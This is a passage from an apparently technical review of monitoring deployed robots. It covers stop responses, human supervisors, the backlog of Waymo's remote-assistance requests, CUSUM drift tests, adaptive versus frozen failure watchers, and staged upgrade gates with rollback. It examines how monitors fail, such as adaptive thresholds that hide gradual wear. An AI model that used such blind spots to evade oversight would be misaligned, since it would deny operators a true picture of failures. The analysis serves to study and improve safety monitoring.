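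The next table compares the main responses.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | When it can fail or do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A short delay | Speed is not the cause of the problem |
| Pause | A delay until the robot resumes | The robot is balancing or blocking someone's way |
| Retry or recover | Extra movement and time | The robot lets go of an object it was holding properly |
| Reset | The whole attempt, plus the reset | The task is too hard, so the robot fails again |
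| Call a person | That person's attention | The answer comes too late |

A robot can combine these responses, for example by slowing down at a low score and calling a person only if the score keeps rising. Each step needs its own threshold, because the break-even false-alarm rate is much higher for a half-second delay than for a reset.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is often the safe choice for an arm bolted to the floor, but even there, cutting power may release a load. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes three kinds of stop defined in IEC 60204-1, a standard for electrical equipment on machines. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, a category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on.

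A walking humanoid robot falls over if it loses power. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, built a work cell in which a light curtain detects anyone who enters and a safety controller sends the robot a stop command by radio. Established standards cover the equipment up to the moment the command leaves the controller. After that, safety depends on the robot's balancing software, which has no such certification.

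The software may also have to decide whether the robot can stop at all. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained one network to bring a humanoid to a standstill and two others to estimate whether that will work from its current position and speed. If both estimates are favourable over several recent readings, the robot tries to stop upright. Otherwise it goes limp in a controlled way to soften the fall. In simulation, the stopping network kept the robot upright in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts, but became less reliable at around 2 to 3 m/s.

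The two estimates together wrongly approved 3.89% of the stops that would have failed, and 99.78% of the stops they approved were sound. If both figures come from the same attempts, they imply that the system also rejected about a third of the stops that would have worked. Each of these false alarms would make a robot fall when it could have stayed standing, and the fall can break it.

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) suggests keeping the robot in states from which its backup controller can still bring it to a stable stand. A watcher built this way would raise the alarm while the robot can still stop safely, instead of waiting for signs of a fall.

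### The person who answers the alarm

Calling a person helps only if that person makes a better decision than the robot would. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels, which each could redirect once per mission. Novices stepped in earlier than experienced users, and the robot then explored no more, on average, than it did alone. People with more experience improved the result, although in one of the four tunnels the robot did better without any help. Only five participants were experts, but the study suggests that a call for help should go to someone who knows the robot, and that a correct alarm can still lead to a bad intervention. Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help, which favours alarms over constant watching.

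One person can often look after several robots. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised twelve real robots during training. One walked among the robots, reset objects and called for takeovers, while the other controlled robots remotely when needed. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses measurements of a single robot to estimate how busy one operator would be with ten. In the most demanding task, the robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of operation, so ten robots would keep the operator busy for 31% of the time.

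That average doesn't show how often robots need help at the same time. If each robot needs help 3.1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once about 3.6% of the time. The second robot then has to wait, and *Physical AI* notes that a robot needs a safe way to wait if the delay could exceed its safety margin.

Robots are not independent when the same event affects all of them. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests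 as a precaution when its service was new, and says they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

In a filing to California's public utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) states that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The total includes stops not caused by the backlog of requests, such as those in ordinary traffic.

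A stopped car can still do harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's emergency services, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo car blocked its route. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours, mostly on hold, making 31 calls to the company's hotline.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Waymo can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more information and reduces requests. These changes let it handle hundreds of alarms as one event, which adding staff would not do. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote-assistance workers on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If a tenth of the fleet asked for help at once, each worker would have about four requests to answer.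 It is unclear how much spare capacity they have on an ordinary day, because none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's inquiry disclosed how often remote workers step in (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

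## Whether a watcher can follow drift across many runs

To detect behavioural drift, a watcher has to compare runs over weeks or months against a reference. Developers disagree about whether the watcher itself should stay fixed to provide that reference. Most train it before release and then leave it unchanged. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* argues that it should keep learning, because the lighting, objects, gripper pads and control policy all change after release. The main objection is that such a watcher may gradually learn to classify a worn robot as normal.

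### Four sources of change

The surroundings change when somebody moves a camera or paints a wall, and the robot's body changes through wear. The control policy changes when its developers release an update. Updates could be frequent in some fleets. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), for example, tests a method that improves control policies using the experience of 96 deployed robots. The watcher's accuracy can also change, even if the robot succeeds as often as before, because a detector trained on activations from one version of the policy may not work with the next.

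Some systems change without any update. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that a software agent that remembers earlier sessions changes from one week to the next, so old test results gradually lose their value. The same would apply to a robot that remembers past tasks.

A rising failure rate shows that something has changed, and comparing robots can help narrow down the cause. If one robot gets worse while its neighbours do not, wear is a likely cause. If every robot in one building gets worse, an engineer should check the building first. If every robot everywhere gets worse on the same day, the engineer should start with the latest update. These comparisons don't measure the watcher's accuracy. That requires checking its alarms against how the runs ended, which takes many runs when the robot rarely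 fails. If 5% of runs fail, 145 runs contain only about seven failures, too few to distinguish a watcher that detects 90% of failures from one that detects 70%.

### A running total of failures

The standard tool for detecting a small, lasting rise in failures is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Hospitals use it to monitor surgery, where most operations also succeed.

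Suppose a robot normally fails in 5% of its runs, and its owner wants to know if the rate rises to 10%. Each run changes a running total by the logarithm of a ratio: how likely the outcome is at the bad rate, divided by how likely it is at the normal rate. A failure is twice as likely at the bad rate, so it adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693. A success is slightly less likely, so it changes the total by ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054. If the total would fall below zero, the program sets it to zero. An alarm sounds when the total reaches a limit, here 3. In this invented sequence, failures come unusually close together:

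| Runs | Outcome | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 successes | 0 |
| 11 | failure | 0.69 |
| 12–21 | 10 successes | 0.15 |
| 22 | failure | 0.85 |
| 23–27 | 5 successes | 0.58 |
| 28–29 | 2 failures | 1.96 |
| 30–34 | 5 successes | 1.69 |
| 35–36 | 2 failures | 3.08, alarm |

At a 10% failure rate, the total rises by an average of 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.054 = 0.0207 per run. At that rate, it would take roughly 145 runs after the change to reach the alarm threshold of 3. The actual average is nearer 110, because the total can't fall below zero and so some of the subtractions are cancelled. The fetching robot does 30 runs an hour, so its alarm would take about four hours on average.

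The floor matters more the longer the robot has worked well. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, explain that a total without a floor keeps falling during good periods, so it takes longer to reveal a later problem. After 1,000 runs at the normal rate, this robot's total would be about −17, and it would then need about 950 runs at the bad rate to reach 3. Steiner and Woodall simulated surgeons with an expected death rate of 10% to compare CUSUM with a popular chart that has no floor. When six patients in a row died just before the hundredth operation, CUSUM was above its limit at that operation in every simulation, and the other chart was above its limit in 32%.

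Even a robot that has not changed will eventually have enough bad luck to cause an alarm. Steiner and Woodall's test for a similar change, with a limit of 2.9, gave a false alarm about once in 1,300 cases. A higher limit makes false alarms much rarer and delays detection by comparatively little. These are approximate averages for the robot in the example:

| Limit | Runs between false alarms | Runs to detect a rise to 10% |
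|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 70 |
| 3 | 1,300 | 110 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 160 |
| 6 | 31,000 | 255 |

The right limit therefore depends on the size of the fleet. If each of 96 robots had its own total and was as busy as the fetching robot, a limit of 3 would produce about 18 false alarms in an eight-hour shift, and a limit of 6 would produce fewer than one. A single total for the whole fleet would detect a bad software update after little more than one run per robot, but it would miss one worn gripper, because that would raise the fleet's failure rate only from 5% to 5.05%.

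In *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020) prefer to set the alarm limit for a fixed number of cases, because the chance of a false alarm approaches 100% as monitoring continues. They simulate many sequences of cases at the normal failure rate, record the highest total in each, and choose the limit that only 5% of the sequences exceed. In their simulations, hospitals with about seven relevant patients a year usually got no alarm within the year even after their results had worsened.

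Rare failures cause a similar delay. If a robot's failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the simple estimate of the delay for a limit of 3 is about 770 runs instead of 145. A very reliable robot can therefore fail twice as often for weeks before the change shows in the failure count.

A robot can also appear to have got worse when its tasks have got harder. Surgeons with sicker patients have the same problem, and the version of CUSUM that Steiner and Woodall recommend adjusts each score for the expected risk. If the test is set to detect a doubling of the odds of failure, then on a task the robot normally fails 2% of the time, a failure adds 0.67 to the running total and a success subtracts 0.02. On a task it normally fails 30% of the time, a failure adds only 0.43 and a success subtracts 0.26. A week of difficult objects then doesn't trigger an alarm by itself, provided someone has estimated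 the difficulty of each task beforehand.

In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) note that when both failure rates are known exactly, no test with the same frequency of false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. Real failure rates are rarely known exactly, and runs are not always independent, since a robot may meet the same awkward cup ten times in a row. Shin and colleagues extend the method to such data with tests that keep the average interval between false alarms above a chosen length. These tests need only modest assumptions, such as a known range for each measurement.

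They demonstrate this on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, using the score difference in each game. The test looked for a change from an average of −1 or worse to an average above +1, and allowed at most one false alarm per 1,000 games on average. It detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. A robot's owner could apply the same kind of test to braking times. If the fetching robot's average rises from 0.4 to 0.7 seconds, the test might detect the wear before it causes failures.

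### Harmful and harmless change

It may seem quicker to test for changes in the robot's camera images, since these arrive many times a second and need no label. But an image can change a great deal without affecting the task. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* recorded how often one VLA model failed under each kind of change in LIBERO-Plus:

| Change | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Lighting | 14% |
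| Background textures | 17% |
| Sensor noise | 23% |
| Object layout | 34% |
| Robot's starting position | 35% |
| Camera viewpoint | 55% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81% |

A test for changed images would probably react to changes in lighting and background, which did little harm here. It could not detect the changed instructions, which did the most harm, because instructions do not alter the scene. The size of a change also matters. In another set of tasks, cutting the light to a quarter of its usual level raised the failure rate from 17% to 42%.

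In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that a warning should depend on whether performance has dropped, and that people are poor judges of which changes matter. They altered images of handwritten digits and gave them to a network trained on clean ones. Moving the digits slightly looked like the mildest change but reduced performance the most.

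Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) apply this idea to robots in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*. They train a control policy with a special method that gives a mathematical upper bound on its average penalty in familiar conditions. The penalty might be 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failed one, or might depend on how close a drone comes to an obstacle. If the penalties in a new place are too high to be consistent with the bound, the detector reports a harmful change. It can also report that conditions are no worse than in training, or that it has too little evidence. In tests with a real arm and a real drone, it needed only a handful of trials to detect harmful changes, such as strong wind. Because the bound depends on the training method, developers cannot simply add the detector to an existing VLA model.

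### Checking after every run

Owners want to check for a decline in a robot's performance after every run, but repeated checks make an ordinary statistical test unreliable. When Podkopaev and Ramdas continuously checked a statistical bound with a 10% chance of error, its error rate soon rose above 10%.

One test for drift compares two cautious estimates of the robot's failure rate. The first is the highest rate consistent with the tests before release. The second is the lowest rate consistent with the runs since release, calculated with a formula that remains valid however often somebody checks it. An alarm sounds when the second estimate exceeds the first by more than a chosen tolerance. For example, if the failure rate before release could have been as high as 6.5% and the owner tolerates an increase of 5 percentage points, the alarm sounds only when the second estimate is above 11.5%.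 The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, even if the robot works for years.

This guarantee is stronger than CUSUM's, but it can make the test very slow. When the failure rate may vary over time, the test tracks the average rate since release, so a long good period hides a later rise in failures, much as it does in a total without a floor. If a robot fails in 5% of its first 1,000 runs and 10% of later runs, the average takes another 1,000 runs to reach 7.5%. With a tolerance of 2.5 points, an alarm before then would be false by the test's definition.

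Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy in which the watcher starts a new test at every run and raises an alarm when any test does. Some test then starts close to when a decline begins, so earlier successes don't hide it. With so many tests, a false alarm will eventually happen, but if each test has at most a 0.1% chance of ever raising one, the average interval between false alarms is at least 1,000 runs. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops a related method and shows that it detects larger increases in errors sooner. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) drops the requirement to divide the possibilities into "before" and "after" in advance, which would help an owner who does not know what a decline will look like.

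All these tests require the outcomes of runs, and people can label only so many. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few reliable labels with many automatic ones. Suppose a vision-language model labels 1,600 runs and a person reviews 100 of them. The model labels 6% of the unreviewed runs and 5% of the reviewed ones as failures, but the person finds failures in 8% of the reviewed ones. The model's failure rate for the reviewed runs is 3 percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate for the unreviewed runs is 6% plus 3 points, or 9%.

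In an image-classification test, Zhang and colleagues had one reliable label for every 15 automatic ones. The error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, while a method using only the reliable labels did so at step 800. A method with no reliable labels raised no alarm during the experiment. The gain is useful but modest. Zhang and colleagues leave robots to future work.

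*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tries to detect harmful shifts after release without outcome labels. Zhang and colleagues object that such methods typically need many more samples and depend on assumptions that are hard to check. Even occasional checks of a robot by a person are therefore valuable, because they can show when the automatic judge has become unreliable.

### A watcher that learns from each outcome

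A test on failures can show that the robot has got worse, but it does not help the watcher recognise the next failing run. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* addresses this with a watcher, SFF, that is updated after every run. SFF starts as a small network that reads a VLA model's activations, as *SAFE* does. The network turns each set of activations into 130 numbers, and its last layer combines them into a score using a weight for each number. Each update recalculates only these weights to fit the outcomes of all the runs so far, with slightly more emphasis on recent ones. It also penalises large departures from the original weights, so a few unusual runs cannot change the score completely.

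Changing the threshold alone would not be enough. Suppose that, after an update, a failing run's score peaks at 0.4 and a successful run's at 0.6. Any threshold low enough to flag the failure also flags the success. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so moving the threshold can't improve it.

The main test on real robots used 434 recorded runs of small robot arms controlled by four VLA models. The recordings switched tasks, or in a few cases versions of the control policy, without any signal to the watcher. Each task had its own version of the VLA model, so changing the task also changed the activations. A frozen copy of the watcher had an average AUROC of 0.62 on the original task and 0.536, close to guessing, after the switch. In the next table, the reset watcher started again on the new task's runs and had the advantage of being told when the switch happened.

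| VLA model | Frozen | Reset at the switch | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.492 | 0.623 | 0.656 |
| π0.5 | 0.552 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| π0 | 0.581 | 0.626 | 0.688 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.666 |
| Average | 0.536 | 0.613 | 0.656 |

SFF did better than the frozen watcher with every model, but an AUROC of 0.656 still means it ranks a failed run and a successful one in the wrong order about a third of the time. It also needs time to adapt. In the first ten runs after a switch, it was no better than the frozen watcher (both 0.53). By runs 21 to 30, it had reached 0.71, against 0.51 for the frozen watcher. With π0, the frozen watcher was equally poor before and after the switch, so SFF's advantage there came from improving a weak detector rather than recovering performance lost in the switch.

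Learning also worsened performance when nothing had changed, evidently because a few extra outcomes added more noise than information. On the original task, SFF's average AUROC was 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the frozen watcher and 0.68 for a version of *SAFE*.

The simulated tests used one type of VLA model and changes such as dimmer light, a moved camera and worn gripper fingers. The gains were smaller than on the real robots:

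| Tasks | Frozen | SFF | Unfamiliarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 0.707 | 0.736 | 0.663 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.698 | 0.748 | 0.805 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.796 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, new starting scenes | 0.719 | 0.752 | 0.756 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, retrained control policy | 0.663 | 0.656 | 0.629 |

SFF did not help in the last set, where the researchers had trained the control policy themselves. The unfamiliarity score is never updated and needs no examples of failure, yet it did clearly better than SFF on LIBERO-Goal. In a smaller follow-up, a fixed comparison of successive plans also matched or beat SFF on four of the five sets. The results support updating a watcher that reads activations, but they don't show that every watcher should be updated. A developer could first try a signal that changes less when the robot changes.

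### The moving threshold

SFF adjusts its threshold separately, and only after successful runs. With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, a success without an alarm lowers the threshold by 0.005, and a success with a false alarm raises it by 0.045. Nine decreases cancel one increase, so the threshold settles where about one success in ten triggers an alarm. After 1,000 successes, the overall false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be within about 2 percentage points of the target, even if conditions have changed. Conformal calibration before release does not guarantee this once conditions change. SFF's rule does not guarantee how many failures it will detect.

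This calculation must exclude failed runs. If the watcher also adjusted its threshold after failures, every correct alarm would raise the threshold. In one simulated test, a watcher that included failures had a false-alarm rate of 0.5% but flagged 29% of failures. The version that counted only successes flagged 94% of failures, with false alarms in 8.2% of successful runs.

Across the simulated tests, SFF's overall false-alarm rate was between 8.2% and 8.9%, but it rose to between 19% and 37% when the light dimmed and the objects changed colour at the same time. In some of these tests more than three quarters of the runs failed, so a block of 60 runs contained only about 14 successes for correcting the threshold. The guarantee covers the average over the whole period, so a long calm stretch can offset a bad one. The real-robot tests do not give a useful false-alarm rate, because each watcher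 had only five runs for setting its first threshold.

### Wrong and missing outcomes

SFF assumes that it receives a correct report of how every run ended. Reversing a fifth of the reported outcomes lowered its AUROC in every set of tasks, by up to 0.038 in simulation and by 0.036 on the real robots. Removing half of the outcomes made little difference in most simulated tests, but it lowered AUROC by 0.060 on the real robots, where there were far fewer runs to learn from.

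A more serious gap arises when the robot stops at an alarm, because nobody finds out whether the run would have succeeded. The researchers simulated this by stopping half of the runs in which an alarm sounded and withholding their outcomes from the last layer. The AUROC changed little, but the threshold still received every outcome, including those of the stopped runs, which would be impossible on a real robot.

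If the robot instead stops at every alarm, the only recorded successes would be runs without an alarm, and each would lower the threshold by 0.005. After 100 successes, the threshold would have fallen by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the robot would probably be stopping all the time. An owner could avoid this by letting some flagged runs continue, but only where a failure would do no serious harm. In more dangerous work, either a person would have to judge from the recording whether each alarm was justified, or the threshold would have to stay fixed.

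### The case for a fixed reference

The same rule that keeps false alarms steady can hide a gradual decline. If the fetching robot's brakes were wearing out, the peak score of its successful runs might rise from about 0.40 by 0.02 a month. With a fixed threshold of 0.50, a typical successful run would trigger an alarm after six months. Those alarms would count as false because the robot still completes its task, but an operator could tell from their growing number that something was wrong. SFF's threshold would rise with the scores, so about one successful run in ten would trigger an alarm every month, and the operator could not detect the decline from the alarm count.

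Learning from outcomes offers some protection, because a failed run is still labelled a failure however common failures become, so SFF should not learn to treat failure as normal. But a run in which the robot brakes late and just misses someone counts as a success. If there are many such runs, the new weights will treat late braking as harmless until it causes a collision. The "unsafe success" results in simulation suggest that preventing this would require labels that cover operating rules as well as completion.

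Learning without outcome labels is riskier. In test-time adaptation, a network continually adjusts itself to new, unlabelled inputs. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, warn that this can reduce a network's accuracy to almost zero, often without outward signs. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* cites earlier work in which networks that adapted for a long time often ended up performing worse than one that had never adapted.

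A moving reference can hide a decline even in a simple count of failures. Suppose the failure rate rises by half a percentage point a month, from 5% to 10% over ten months, and the owner always compares this month with the last. With 1,000 runs a month, chance often changes the rate by a full point, so no single comparison looks alarming. A CUSUM that still uses the original 5% as its normal rate would very probably raise an alarm long before the tenth month, but if somebody updates that rate every month, it might never do so.

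### Keeping a fixed watcher and a learning one

Running both watchers takes little compute. On one core of a small onboard computer, SFF takes about 2.2 ms each time the control policy makes a plan, and the frozen version takes about half that. The learning watcher could raise alarms during runs, while the fixed one provided a record for comparison over months. SFF already partly combines the two ideas, because its penalty keeps the new weights near the original ones. On the real robots, removing that penalty lowered its AUROC by 0.033. But the penalty stays the same strength as outcomes accumulate, so it would protect less against a slow decline than against a few misleading runs.

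Schirmer and colleagues let a network adapt but judge it against a fixed reference. They compare its average error since release with the original network's error on the original data. The network can change by any amount, provided its average error does not rise much above the original level. A robot's owner could likewise let the watcher adapt and judge it against its detection and false-alarm rates at release.

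Keeping a frozen watcher alongside a learning one does not settle every disagreement between them. If the frozen watcher raises more and more alarms while the learning watcher raises none, the robot may be wearing out, or it may only have moved to a room with different wallpaper. After an update to the control policy, a frozen watcher that reads activations may perform close to chance, as it did in the recorded runs, which makes it useless as a reference even though it has not changed.

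A better reference is a measurement whose meaning doesn't depend on the control policy, such as failures per 1,000 runs, braking time, contact force or the number of broken operating rules. The owner can keep the original limits for these measurements while letting the watcher that predicts failures adapt. In the earlier example, a CUSUM on braking time would distinguish brake wear from a change of wallpaper. Someone still has to decide when a baseline no longer applies, for example because the robot has a new gripper, and record the reason. Otherwise an owner could hide any decline by resetting the baseline.

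No study of these watchers has tested this arrangement over months of work. SFF's longest simulated sequences had 740 runs, about 25 hours of work for the fetching robot. Conditions in those sequences changed abruptly and then stayed the same for 60 runs, whereas the worry about learning watchers is about changes too gradual to notice. The real-robot test replayed recordings and covered switches of task or control policy, not wear.

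A useful trial would run a frozen watcher and a learning one side by side on several working robots for at least a few months, without giving either any information about when conditions changed. People would check a random sample of outcomes, including runs without an alarm, and mechanics would measure the wear directly. If the learning watcher kept flagging late braking and weak grasps as the parts wore out, the main objection to it would be much weaker. If its alarm rate stayed steady while the physical measurements got worse, owners would need a separate fixed test for every kind of decline they cared about.

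## What monitoring after activation adds to testing before it

Unlike wear, a software update happens on a date the developers choose, so they can test the new version before it controls a working robot. Developers disagree about how much this testing can establish. If it could establish nearly everything, monitoring would be little more than a backup. Richard and colleagues, who reviewed 240 practices for testing and evaluating AI systems, conclude that some evidence about military software agents can be gathered only once the agents are in service, which makes the decision to field a system "a continuing act".

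### Chosen conditions and large numbers

Testing and monitoring differ in four ways that affect what each can find:

| | Testing before activation | Monitoring afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the conditions | The tester, who can stage rare hazards | Customers, passers-by and chance |
| Who knows the right outcome | The tester, who set up the situation | Often nobody, until a person reviews the recording |
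| Number of runs | Hundreds or thousands | Possibly tens of thousands a day across a fleet |
| Cost of a mistake | A broken test object, or nothing in a simulator | Injury, damage or a lost customer |

The number of runs limits what a test can show. 300 test runs without a violation show with 95% confidence only that the true violation rate is below about 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ is 4.9%). A control policy that breaks the rule in 0.1% of its runs would show no violation in 74% of such tests (0.999³⁰⁰), but would cause about 20 violations a day in a fleet that completes 20,000 runs a day.

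A longer test helps, but slowly. It would take about 60,000 clean runs of the control policy to show with the same confidence that this fleet would average less than one violation a day. The fleet does that many in three days, but a single fetching robot, at 30 runs an hour, would need 2,000 hours. A simulator could finish sooner, but its result would apply to the real robot only as far as the simulation is accurate.

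Testers are much more likely to find violations if they know which situations cause them. Suppose that all the violations happen when a person steps out from behind a shelf, which occurs in one run in 100. A control policy with an overall violation rate of 0.1% then breaks the rule in 10% of those encounters, and a test with 30 staged encounters has a 96% chance of producing at least one violation. But testers have to anticipate the situation before they can stage it. Monitoring doesn't require that foresight, because the deployed robots will encounter people stepping out from behind shelves during normal operation.

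A large number of runs is useful only if somebody can find the violations in them. With violations this rare, a watcher that detects 60% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 12 violations a day, along with about 1,000 good runs. Checking measured speed against a limit would produce far fewer false alarms. For violations that are harder to measure, people would have to review a sample of runs before the owner could estimate the violation rate.

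### A staged path to activation

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose moving each new version of a skill, such as grasping, through increasingly realistic stages. The software first registers the version as a candidate that the robot cannot yet use, then runs four compatibility checks. The interface check tests whether the rest of the software can still call the skill, and the policy check tests whether the operating rules cover everything the new version can do. The behavioural check compares the new version's success, speed, retries, violations, anomalies and recoveries with those of the current one. The recovery check tests whether the robot could still stop safely or return to the old version after a failure.

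In one example, a new grasping skill succeeds more often, but it grips 40% harder and skips an optional alignment step. Every grasp stays below the force limit, so a program that checks individual actions would find nothing wrong. The behavioural check, however, shows that the anomaly rate has risen from 5% to 18%. The recovery check also finds a problem, because the procedure for returning to the old version relied on the alignment step.

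A version that passes these checks goes to a sandbox, an isolated simulation with added noise, delays and missing tools. It then goes through a shadow run, in which it receives the same live inputs as the current version, which keeps command of the robot. The new version is activated only if the results are acceptable for the setting. The same version might get full control in a simulator, limited control on a real robot and none near people. After activation, the Execution Watcher keeps monitoring the new version, and the system can roll back to the earlier one.

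Qin and colleagues tested this path in a simulator with three skills: grasping, aligning and placing an object. The next table gives the averages after six rounds of upgrades, over 15 repetitions.

| | No upgrades | Every upgrade activated | Staged path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Activated versions that led to unsafe behaviour | 0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Runs that broke or nearly broke a rule | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

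The safety difference is large, but the staged path raised task success by only 1.9 percentage points, about a quarter of the 7.4-point gain from activating every upgrade. These averages don't support Qin and colleagues' claim that the staged path preserves most of the benefit of upgrading. The 1.9-point gain is also small compared with the variation between repetitions.

In a separate test of the compatibility checks, each repetition used 18 good versions and 24 with planted faults. The checks admitted all the good versions and stopped 18 of the faulty ones. The six that passed had one of two faults, each of which appeared in all three skills. One fault raised the anomaly rate by 0.04, just under the limit of 0.05. The other lowered a score for recovery readiness from 0.82 to 0.76, which was within the permitted range. Qin and colleagues report that later stages caught both.

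A limit on the difference between successive versions also allows small losses to add up. If five upgrades each raised the anomaly rate by four percentage points, all five would pass, and the rate would go from 5% to 25%. Comparing each candidate with the original release as well would prevent this, for the same reason that a drift test needs a fixed reference. Small differences also take many runs to detect. Distinguishing an anomaly rate of 9% from one of 5% takes about 500 runs of each version, if the developer accepts a 5% chance of rejecting an unchanged version and a 20% chance of missing the increase.

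### What a shadow run can detect

The sandbox exposed 60% of the regressions that Qin and colleagues detected before activation, and the other 40% appeared only in shadow runs. For example, the sandbox missed every case of unstable retrying, while the shadow runs found eight per repetition. The shadow runs also found 17 cases of rule-related drift that the sandbox had missed. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to live inputs and less regular timing.

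The 40% greatly overstates what shadow runs added, because it is a share of detections rather than of faulty versions. The sandbox made 48 detections per repetition, which implies about 80 in total, so some versions must have produced several. Qin and colleagues calculated that skipping the shadow run would reduce the share of faulty versions intercepted from 75.0% to 66.7%, a difference of two versions in 24.

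Shadow runs have a further limitation on a real robot, because only one version can move the arm at a time. Suppose the current version reaches for a cup from the left and the new one would have reached from the right. Half a second later, the camera shows the arm somewhere the new version would not have put it, so the new version's later proposals are weak evidence of how its own attempt would have ended. Qin and colleagues avoid this by running the new version in a parallel simulator, where it can finish the attempt and they can count its retries, but the result then depends on the simulator. A shadow run on live inputs alone works best for decisions that both versions face in the same position, such as whether to start moving while a person is nearby.

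### Problems in the upgrade results

Qin and colleagues also tested what happens when conditions change after activation, by adding sensor noise, delaying the motors, changing the objects, or doing all three. Rollback to the earlier software version restored safe operation in 79.6% of 240 attempts (the abstract gives 79.8%). A real robot could do worse, because only a simulator can restore an earlier physical state instantly. The earlier version also has to work with the same noisy sensor.

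To estimate what each stage contributes, Qin and colleagues compared the complete path with versions that lacked one or more stages. Only two of the comparison's eight rows, the complete path and the unscreened upgrades, come from full experiments. The researchers calculated the other six from recorded traces. In one passage they report that reruns of two rows agreed with the calculations to within 2 percentage points, but in another they list reruns of the same rows as future work. In every row except the one for unscreened upgrades, the shares of faulty versions intercepted and activated add up to only 75%, which leaves six of the 24 unaccounted for. The comparison is reasonable evidence that the stages catch different faults, but exactly how much each contributes is uncertain.

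It is unclear how many good versions the system rejects, because the paper uses the abbreviation FAR for two different rates. It formally defines FAR as the share of faulty versions that the system activates. In a test of three settings, the system intercepted every faulty version, so FAR should have been zero by that definition. The paper instead reports a FAR of 54.4% with the simulation profile, 58.9% with the profile for real robots and 64.4% with the one for robots near people. Qin and colleagues attribute the increase to stricter settings rejecting more good versions, so FAR here probably means the share of good versions rejected. If so, the system rejected more than half of the good versions in every setting.

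They also found that raising all four compatibility limits by 10% stopped every faulty version. However, that change would put the limit for the interface score at 1.045, and even the good versions scored only 1.00, so no version could have passed unless the program caps the limit. A gate that rejects every version also stops all the faulty ones, so a test of a gate also has to measure how many good versions it admits.

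### Blocking a bad version or rolling it back

A gate stops a bad version before it can do any harm, but every upgrade has to wait for the test. Rollback activates upgrades immediately and reverses the ones that perform badly. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, compared the two in a simulation where a pair of robot arms had to put a peg in a hole. They retrained the robot's skills over 13 rounds and, in rounds 5, 8 and 11, replaced the new version with one they had damaged by adding random noise to its networks. Four repetitions gave 12 damaged versions for each method.

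The gate ran the new and current versions 30 times each and admitted the new one if its average reward was no more than 10% below the current one's. Reward here is a running measure of progress on the task. The rollback method activated every version, then restored the previous one if reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

| | Gate | Rollback | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
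| Damaged versions stopped or reversed | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 | none |
| Average fall in reward after damage | none | 17.6% | 14.5% |
| Undamaged versions rejected or reversed | 22.5% | 0% | none |
| Extra test runs per round | 60 | 0 | 0 |

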